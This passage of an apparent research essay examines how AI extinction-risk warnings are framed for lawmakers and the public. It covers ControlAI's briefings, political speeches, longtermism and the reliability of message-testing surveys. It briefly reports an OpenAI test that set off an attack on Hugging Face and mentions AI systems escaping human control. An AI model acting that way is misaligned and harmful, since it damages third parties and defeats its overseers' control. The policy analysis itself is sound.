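The statement begins with the warning from Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. It then says superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. It doesn't describe anyone's death or mention future generations. The request was also easy for Labour members to support, since their own government had already promised it.

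García Martínez found that the source of the warning mattered a great deal. When a campaigner just said that AI posed an extinction risk, lawmakers were likely to ask how, and the campaigner had to make the case without any authority of their own. Quoting the Center for AI Safety's statement and handing over the list of signatories worked better. Some lawmakers were surprised or uncomfortable to see people who were building AI on the list, which gave García Martínez an opening to explain what worried those people.

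Other successful arguments were about voters and existing law. García Martínez brought press articles, which lawmakers often asked to keep, and a YouGov poll in which 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. Another argument was that engineers must show a bridge or an aircraft is safe before anyone uses it, so AI companies should have to do the same. A lawmaker can accept these arguments without taking a view on how much future lives matter.

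The objections that García Martínez reports weren't about future lives either. One staff member said ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". One lawmaker assumed that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. Others thought the problem was hopeless, because governments hadn't even managed to remove videos of suicides from the internet.

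García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that by February 2026, ControlAI had given 140 introductory briefings in Britain and had more than 100 supporters. Staff and MPs who saw the statement early on had all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". They were wrong, which is further evidence that people close to an audience can misjudge what it will accept.

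The way support grew suggests lawmakers also paid attention to one another. If one in three of the first 70 lawmakers briefed signed, ControlAI had about 25 supporters in May 2025. It then gained at least about 75 more while giving about 70 more introductory briefings. Some of the new supporters must have signed without a briefing in that period, or signed later, after an earlier one. García Martínez says the first ten signatures were the hardest to get, and that after 40 or 50 the campaign began to spread by itself. Supporters introduced their colleagues, and more constituents wrote to their MPs.

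Party affiliation made little difference to how these meetings went. It mattered more whether a lawmaker had studied computer science or had worked on other problems that require many people to cooperate, such as protecting the environment. Superintelligence could feel overwhelming and somewhat distant compared with a constituency problem such as a poor bus service. After one lawmaker interrupted to ask what they could do about it, García Martínez began suggesting next steps earlier in meetings.

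The campaign has since grown to more than 110 UK supporters, according to Andrea in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, which also counts two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. ControlAI has also briefed over 100 members of the US Congress and their staff. Some UK supporters have called for a ban on superintelligence, which goes much further than the original statement.

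This is good evidence that the word "extinction" doesn't make a message unacceptable to legislators, but weak evidence about which framing works best, because ControlAI had no comparison group that heard about future generations instead. Lawmakers who agree to a 45-minute meeting are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the invitation, and signing a statement is a small commitment. Most of the elected officials whom Soares asked to comment on his book declined, perhaps because endorsing a book that predicts everyone's death is riskier than agreeing with Nobel laureates.

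### Who do leaders say is at risk?

British ministers referred to future generations several times around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Amodei's two 2026 essays on slowing AI down make their case for acting without referring to future generations.

| Statement | What the speaker hopes to achieve | Reference to later generations |
|---|---|---|
| Official summary of Rishi Sunak's speech, October 2023 | Deal with the risks so as to gain the benefits | Opportunities "for future generations" |
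| Sunak's speech | Keep listeners safe and give them a better future | "you and your children" |
| Michelle Donelan's speech to the AI Fringe, 2023 | Develop AI safely for "a brighter future" | Responsibility "to future generations" |
| Donelan's Guildhall speech, 2023 | Support both innovation and safety | "a legacy for generations to come" |
| Opening of Amodei's first essay, September 2026 | Prevent loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption | None |
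| Introduction to Amodei's second essay, November 2026 | Prevent cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control | None |

None of the four British phrases describes future people as victims of extinction. The official summary published with Sunak (2023), *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, mentions future generations only in connection with AI's benefits. In the transcript, *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI*, Sunak promises to "keep you safe" and to give "you and your children" the opportunities AI can bring. This is close to the descendants framing, but Sunak promises the children opportunities instead of warning that they could die.

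Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, came closest to a moral argument about the future. In *Secretary of State speech to AI Fringe*, she says the government has a responsibility "not just to ourselves but to future generations" to see that AI develops safely. The promised reward is again a brighter future with AI. In *Science and Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan's speech at Guildhall*, the legacy she describes is the government's own approach to AI. Politicians use similar phrases about schools, railways and the national debt, so these phrases are weak evidence that longtermism had influenced anyone.

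Sunak relied on experts when he talked about extinction. The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) reports that he quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement. A politician who quotes hundreds of scientists doesn't have to defend the claim personally. ControlAI later found that citing experts was also effective with legislators.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) uses the lives of people alive today mainly to explain why AI is worth building. He writes that his father died of a disease that was cured a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He still wants companies to slow down, so he evidently thinks the danger justifies some delay in these cures. But a reader who doubts the danger could take the story about his father as a reason to go faster, as MacAskill feared in 2022.

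*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies, and limit how fast companies could use AI to build better AI. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) was frustrated that Amodei had again opened with AI's great potential and asserted without argument that careful work could make the risks very small.

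David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that powerful companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that he argued large companies could absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, while the many businesses that build small custom models couldn't. His argument concerns harm to today's entrepreneurs.

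Some of Amodei's proposals are hard to explain as attempts to protect Anthropic. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with the new rules shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. But Sacks could be wrong about Amodei's motives and still right about the costs to small companies. To answer him on costs, Amodei would have to show that the rules could exempt harmless models, or that small models are dangerous too, as safety advocates have long argued, and talking about a different group of victims wouldn't help him do either.

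### What members of Congress talk about

American legislators have mostly discussed harms that are easier to see. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes a congressional discussion in April that turned "toward the existential". Yet the members' worries included ones about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots and about AI systems that generate pornographic images of real people. One Republican worried that an AI model might refuse on moral grounds to let the armed forces kill.

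Some senators have since focused on loss of control. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban the development of superintelligence and pause AI development more broadly. He also arranged a bipartisan briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers", a phrase that doesn't specify who would be harmed. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about an attack on the AI company Hugging Face that one of OpenAI's tests had set off. A senator can respond to an incident like that by questioning a company and setting a deadline, but can't respond that way to a warning about the next thousand years.

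Laws and bills also tend to define AI catastrophes by the deaths they cause. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Anthropic met a backlash when it backed a bill defining a catastrophic incident as one that causes at least 50 deaths, although laws in California and elsewhere contain similar provisions. Such a threshold counts only people who are alive when the incident happens, and a legislator can support it without believing that AI could kill everyone.

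Even a danger within a few years may develop faster than a legislature can respond. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown, the United States had a voluntary agreement among AI companies but no new laws. This does not show that the warnings failed, because eleven weeks is a short time for Congress. However, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

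### Did longtermism become a political liability?

Since 2023, politicians have repeatedly attacked AI safety campaigners, usually accusing them of neglecting present harms, spreading panic or serving the interests of AI companies. Few of these attacks have been about the campaigners' concern for people in the far future.

Vice-President Kamala Harris made the first of these criticisms in London during the 2023 summit. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) records Politico's summary of the speech, "Existential to who?" Harris asked whether it wasn't existential for an older man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm. She wanted governments to address harms that people were already suffering as well as the dangers the summit had been called to discuss. Sunak hadn't asked anyone in his speech to put the far future first, so leaving out longtermism didn't prevent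 this criticism.

Effective altruism has been an easier target than longtermism. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told the newspaper that this network was directing attention towards speculative dangers and away from existing ones. In February 2026, during a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism. Although the first attack concerned the funding of policy advice and the second concerned control over military AI, the movement's name helped in both cases to make its members look like outsiders with an agenda.

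The attacks after September 2026 didn't rely on the movement. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports Sacks's suggestion that Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated". Sacks also described fears about AI as "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). In October, Senator Bernie Moreno complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary", and Senator John Curtis told Curi that the industry was out of touch with ordinary Americans. Democrats were just as hostile, but they objected to billionaires making decisions about public safety, and to AI's effects on workers and children. None of the lawmakers Curi quotes mentions longtermism.

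Perhaps longtermism escaped criticism in 2026 because advocates had largely stopped mentioning it to politicians. If Amodei had appealed to the interests of trillions of unborn people, his opponents might well have ridiculed him for it. He had already warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 had made a backlash inevitable by using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction. But campaigners can use such language even when they talk only about people alive today. Judging by the documented attacks, the link with effective altruism has been a modest liability, and campaigners have gained little protection by no longer appealing to the long-term future.

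### Laws that do mention future generations

Electoral incentives haven't stopped some governments from formally committing themselves to people who aren't born yet. The strongest example in Britain is Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015. It requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and to work towards seven goals, including a healthier and more equal Wales. A Future Generations Commissioner advises these bodies and reviews what they do.

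The commissioner can make recommendations but can't overrule a decision. The best-known test was a plan to build a motorway around Newport. The commissioner at the time, Sophie Howe, argued against it, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. The first minister cited the road's cost and environmental damage, so it is unclear how much the act contributed. In the same year, the High Court refused to let campaigners use the act to challenge a school closure, partly because the act's duties were so general.

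The act may have been easier to pass because its goals, such as better health and cleaner air, also benefit people now. It applies to public bodies, so it could influence how a Welsh council or hospital uses AI, but it gives the commissioner no authority over the companies that develop AI models.

In September 2024, United Nations member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, which goes further in its language but isn't legally binding. It commits them to take later generations into account and to plan further ahead, and they won't formally review their progress until 2028. The declaration describes future generations as people who don't yet exist but *will* inherit the planet. Like the British and American cost-benefit rules, this definition leaves out the people who would never be born if humanity died out.

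The declaration on future generations refers to new technologies only in general terms. The UN's practical work on AI came from another agreement adopted on the same day, the Global Digital Compact, which called for an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025.

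## How far can message tests be trusted?

Most evidence about which warnings persuade people comes from short online surveys, in which paid participants read a few sentences, or at most a few pages, and then answer questions. Researchers can learn a lot from these surveys, but a different wording, question or sample can easily reverse the result. Most tests of AI messages have also been too small to detect the differences that matter.

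### Several changes at once

Messages about different victims usually also differ in wording, vividness or when the harm would happen, so if one message is more persuasive, researchers can't tell whether the choice of victims made the difference. They can avoid this problem by changing one thing at a time.

*Framing EA* (Moss, 2025) describes two tests of slogans by Rethink Priorities. In the first, 1,453 Americans rated slogans that the managers of the effective altruist website were considering. Slogans containing "doing good better" did worse than the others, but the team noticed this only after seeing the results, and the slogans also differed in other ways. It therefore gave another 1,006 Americans pairs of slogans that differed only in that phrase, such as "a framework for doing the most good" and "a framework for doing good better". People again preferred "the most good" by a considerable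 margin, almost certainly because of the phrase itself.

The same approach works for longer texts. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, edited published articles into two versions with the same content, one that described AI in human terms, such as saying that models "think", and one that didn't. The 718 Americans who read one version or the other ended up with much the same opinions about AI. Another 97 people read articles warning of severe dangers from AI, and their opinions changed substantially. This showed that a single reading session could change people's minds, which makes the similar results for the two versions much more informative.

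Switching a warning's focus from present lives to future lives is a bigger change than Hou and colleagues made, because it gives readers a different reason to act. But the warning still describes the same danger, so the effect could still be small.

### Liking, believing and signing

People are poor judges of which messages will change them. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers asked people to rate many short health messages, and several scored higher than a standard one. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* reports that the researchers then gave four messages to separate groups. All four made people more willing to follow health guidelines than no message did, but none consistently beat the standard message. One that appealed to reciprocity did better at first, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers repeated the test about two weeks later. Trippenbach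 and colleagues' contest between 18 AI messages resembles the rating stage, without the experiments that followed.

A message that changes attitudes may not get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk with British adults for about seven minutes and try to persuade them to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Across two studies with 14,779 people, the conversations greatly increased signing, by almost 20 percentage points in the second study. Of the eight strategies tested, giving people facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but produced the fewest extra signatures. The researchers found no correlation between a strategy's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing, though with only eight strategies they could easily have missed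 a moderate one.

Part of the reason may be that attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. If warnings about AI work the same way, one framing could be better at convincing sceptics and the other at getting people who are already worried to sign a petition.

Measuring feelings is no safer as a substitute for measuring policy support. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes two experiments, one on science funding and one on satellite cybersecurity, in which people worked with an AI system to write a story about their own life under a particular policy future. Compared with reading an expert's text, writing the story made the risk feel closer by almost the same amount in both experiments, 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. But policy attitudes moved by 0.16 standard deviations on science funding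 and 0.54 on satellites. Someone who measured only closeness would have expected similar effects on policy attitudes.

### From 7% to 59%

The share of people who seem worried about extinction from AI depends heavily on how the pollster asks. In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to raise awareness of these dangers, asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. About 7% mentioned AI or something like it, such as robots. The group also put an open question to Dutch people, and Rethink Priorities put one to 1,452 British adults in 2024. Far more people express concern when the pollster brings up AI first:

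| What people had to do | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Name AI unprompted among three causes of extinction | Americans, December 2022 | 7% |
| The same | Dutch adults | 11% |
| The same | British adults, 2024 | 9% |
| Pick AI from a list of possible causes | British adults, 2023 | 17% |
| Say they were concerned about AI ending the human race | Americans, April 2023 | 46% |
| Agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | Americans, 2023 | 59% |

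Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may think of it but worry about looking silly. If they haven't thought of it, raising the subject could matter more than whether the warning is about present or future lives.

A question's format can even affect whether concern seems to be rising. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share naming AI rose to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% later in 2026. When YouGov asked about concern, the share who were concerned barely changed, from 46% in April 2023 to 45% in spring 2026. Both results could be right if AI now comes to mind more easily but the share of people who are worried hasn't grown.

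The samples may also explain part of the difference. The Observatory recruited 300 people each time through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Prolific's American users are unusually liberal and well educated, and a commenter on an earlier Observatory study noted that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. YouGov found that concern rose sharply among liberals but not among conservatives, so a liberal sample could show a steep rise while the national figure stayed flat. The Observatory doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful on its own. Many experiments on AI messages, including Hoes and Gilardi's, also used Prolific, so they may share this bias unless the researchers corrected for it.

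Smaller details, such as the answer format, also affect results. When AI Impacts asked Americans for the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similar, people gave substantially lower answers if they picked a range than if they used a slider or typed a number. The ranges included "less than 1%", which may have made a very low answer seem more acceptable.

### Guessing what the researcher wants

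Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, describes an Observatory study in which 500 Americans and Dutch people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, before and after reading an article or watching a video about the danger. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. But the study had no comparison group, and one of the videos was titled "WE ARE ALL GOING TO D1E", so participants could almost certainly guess that their second estimate was supposed to be higher.

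The Observatory's study also counted everyone who raised their estimate as more aware, and everyone else as unaffected. In AI Impacts' main survey, 20% of participants raised their estimates after reading an argument and 15% lowered them. The Observatory's method would have counted the first group as more aware and the second as unaffected.

A control group that reads about something else, such as gardening, only partly solves the problem, because only the people who read a warning about AI can guess its purpose. Comparing two warnings is safer, since both groups can make the same guess.

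### Outside the survey

People also learn less from a message they have already heard, which may be why newcomers to the subject changed their views most in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The idea that AI could end humanity was probably new to many participants in the Observatory's first surveys. It is much less likely to be new to people after September 2026, so older rankings of messages may no longer hold.

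Most tests also measure opinions within minutes of showing the message. Otto cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects last, and in Alexander's experiment with his blog's readers, two-thirds of the effect remained after a month. Those figures are fairly encouraging, but nobody seems to have checked whether fear for one's own life fades faster than concern for future generations. If it does, the present-lives framing could be more persuasive at first but less persuasive a month later.

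Outside a survey, people who hear a warning also hear replies to it. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, which combines many earlier studies, reports that evidence against a policy reduces support about as much as evidence for it raises support. Tests that leave out replies probably favour warnings about people alive today, which are more open to the objection that slowing AI down would delay cures.

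### Who paid for the test?

Many of the people testing AI messages want a particular result, or at least want the public to act. Trippenbach and colleagues, for example, work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They choose which messages to test and which findings to lead with. Their aims don't make their results wrong, and campaigners have good reason to find out which messages work.

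A dispute in March 2026 shows how much those choices can matter. Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm that works with Democrats, reported that AI had grown in importance to voters more than any other issue over the past year, though it still ranked 29th out of 39. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) accused the firm of leading with the 69% of Americans who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful, and burying an almost even split between optimism and pessimism about AI's future. The firm had also tested a political advert claiming that AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure ITIF said had no credible basis.

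ITIF is a think tank that promotes technological innovation, so it also has a stake, but its complaint about the advert is still valid for anyone using the results. If voters responded to the 75% figure, the test can't show how they would respond to a more defensible number.

### How many people does a test need?

Even an honest, well-worded test can fail because it is too small. Suppose half of the people who read one message support a law, and a researcher wants to know whether another message raises that to 53%. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

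*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

Here *p* is the starting level of support, 0.5, and *d* is the difference to detect, 0.03. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The answer is about 4,360 people per group. Halving the difference quadruples the number, so small effects quickly become expensive to find:

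| People in each group | Difference the test has an 80% chance of detecting |
|---|---|
| 300 | 11 points |
| 700 | 7.5 points |
| 1,000 | 6.3 points |
| 4,360 | 3 points |
| 39,200 | 1 point |

Two of Rethink Priorities' 2024 pilots had about 700 people in each group. The pilots used seven-point ratings, which carry more information than yes-or-no answers, so they could detect somewhat smaller differences than the table suggests. But climate messages typically raise policy support by only a few points compared with no message, and the difference between two reasonable messages is likely to be even smaller.

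Small tests also exaggerate the differences they find. With 700 people per group, a result has to reach about 5.2 points to count as statistically significant. If the true difference is three points, only about one test in five will reach that threshold, and each of those will overstate the difference by at least 70%. A campaigner who reads only the significant results will expect far too much from the winning message.

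Researchers need fewer people if they also ask about opinions beforehand and adjust for those earlier answers. If the earlier answers explain half of the variation in the later ones, the required number falls by half. Researchers also have to allow for people who drop out or don't read the message. Powdthavee and colleagues recruited 3,000 parents for their experiment with letters from the future, enough for an 85% chance of detecting a five-point rise in donations. Only 2,422 parents passed the quality checks, and only 1,654 of those read both futures, so the chance of detecting such a rise was considerably lower.

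### Can experienced campaigners guess instead?

Although testing is hard, relying on experienced staff may not be a good alternative. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, measured the effects of 172 real messages about 21 political issues, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt. They asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict those effects. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), 91% of the practitioners had been directly involved in developing messages. Both groups did barely better than chance. The practitioners didn't do meaningfully better than the public once the researchers allowed for the public's tendency to expect large effects, and neither long experience nor expertise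 in the issue helped.

Broockman and colleagues had fewer than 400 observations per message on average, so chance must have affected their estimates of which messages worked, which can make any forecaster look less accurate than they are. *Politicizing mask-wearing* found more skill among experts. Academics and practitioners predicted the effects of seven messages about masks better than the public did, although all groups overestimated them. But the phrase "doing good better", which MacAskill used as the title of his first book, did badly in Rethink Priorities' experiments. Expert opinion may therefore help a campaign choose which messages to test, but it is a poor reason to skip the test.

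Another option is to follow general rules about persuasion. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) checked many such rules against 617 adverts that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020. Some of the researchers worked for Swayable, which ran the tests, but they analysed every eligible experiment, so neither they nor the campaigns could leave out disappointing ones.

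The average advert shifted people's voting intentions by 2.3 points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in the lower-level races of 2020, and 0.8 points in that year's presidential race. Adverts' effects typically varied by about half the size of the average effect. This difference is tiny for any one viewer, but a campaign that reaches millions of people could win a close election by choosing a better advert.

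Hewitt and colleagues found little support for the usual theories about what makes an advert work, such as that it should have a negative tone, give new facts, include testimonials or appeal to anger. Features that seemed to help in 2018 often didn't help in 2020. Advice to talk about people alive today may likewise hold for only one audience in one year. Adverts for candidates differ from warnings about AI, though. Voters already know a great deal about presidential candidates, so messages on a newer issue may vary more in how well they work.

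The differences between these adverts were also too small for an ordinary survey to detect. In 2018, a typical gap between a good advert and an average one was 1.5 points, and a survey with a yes-or-no question would need about 17,400 people per group to detect it. Hewitt and colleagues could estimate how much adverts vary only by combining results from hundreds of them.

### The experiment nobody has run

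No published experiment seems to have described a single AI catastrophe and varied only whose lives would be lost. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment was about AI and had a control group and 10,800 participants, but it compared extinction with everyday harms. Powdthavee and colleagues came closer in method by having parents read about the same two futures in a letter from either their own child or a stranger. But this changed who was speaking as well as whose life was at stake, and the subject was climate change.

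A better test would begin every warning with the same sentence: "Some leading AI researchers think there is a 10% chance that AI systems will escape human control and wipe out humanity within ten years." Each group would then read a different second sentence.

| Group | Second sentence |
|---|---|
| Present-lives | "Everyone alive today would die, including the people you love." |
| Descendants | "Our children and grandchildren would die, including the ones you love." |
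| Long-future | "No later generation would ever live, including those who would have carried on what you love." |
| Warning only | A neutral sentence of similar length |
| Control | Both sentences about something other than AI |

The researchers should write several versions of each second sentence and assign them at random, so that the result doesn't depend on one clumsy phrase. Supporters of each framing should approve the wording before anyone sees the data. Participants should also say afterwards how likely they think the catastrophe is and when they expect it. If people who read about later generations expect the disaster later, even though the text says ten years, that could explain a weaker response.

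The main question should ask about support for a particular law, such as compulsory safety tests before release. Another should ask about delaying advanced AI for several decades, because people who think only of present lives may worry more about losing new medicines. To measure whether people will take an action that requires effort, the researchers could copy Hackenburg and colleagues, who counted a signature only if people went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. They could also show half of each group a rebuttal from the other side.

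With five groups of 4,360, the experiment would need 21,800 people. Comparing each of the three framings with the other two raises the chance of a false positive, and a standard correction for this increases the total to about 29,000. That is expensive but realistic, since Goldwert and colleagues recruited more than 31,000 Americans for their climate experiment. The researchers should contact everyone again about a month later, in a survey that seems unrelated, and recruit extra people at the start to make up for those who don't reply.

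Officials should be tested in a separate experiment, because they face different pressures and there are far fewer of them. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* describes surveys of such officials in 2022 and 2023, so researchers can reach them. But an experiment that split 1,000 officials into two groups could reliably detect only differences of about nine percentage points or more, so it would make sense to compare just the present-lives and long-future framings and to repeat the test over several years. Researchers could offer officials a briefing on AI safety, instead of a petition to sign, and count how many attend.
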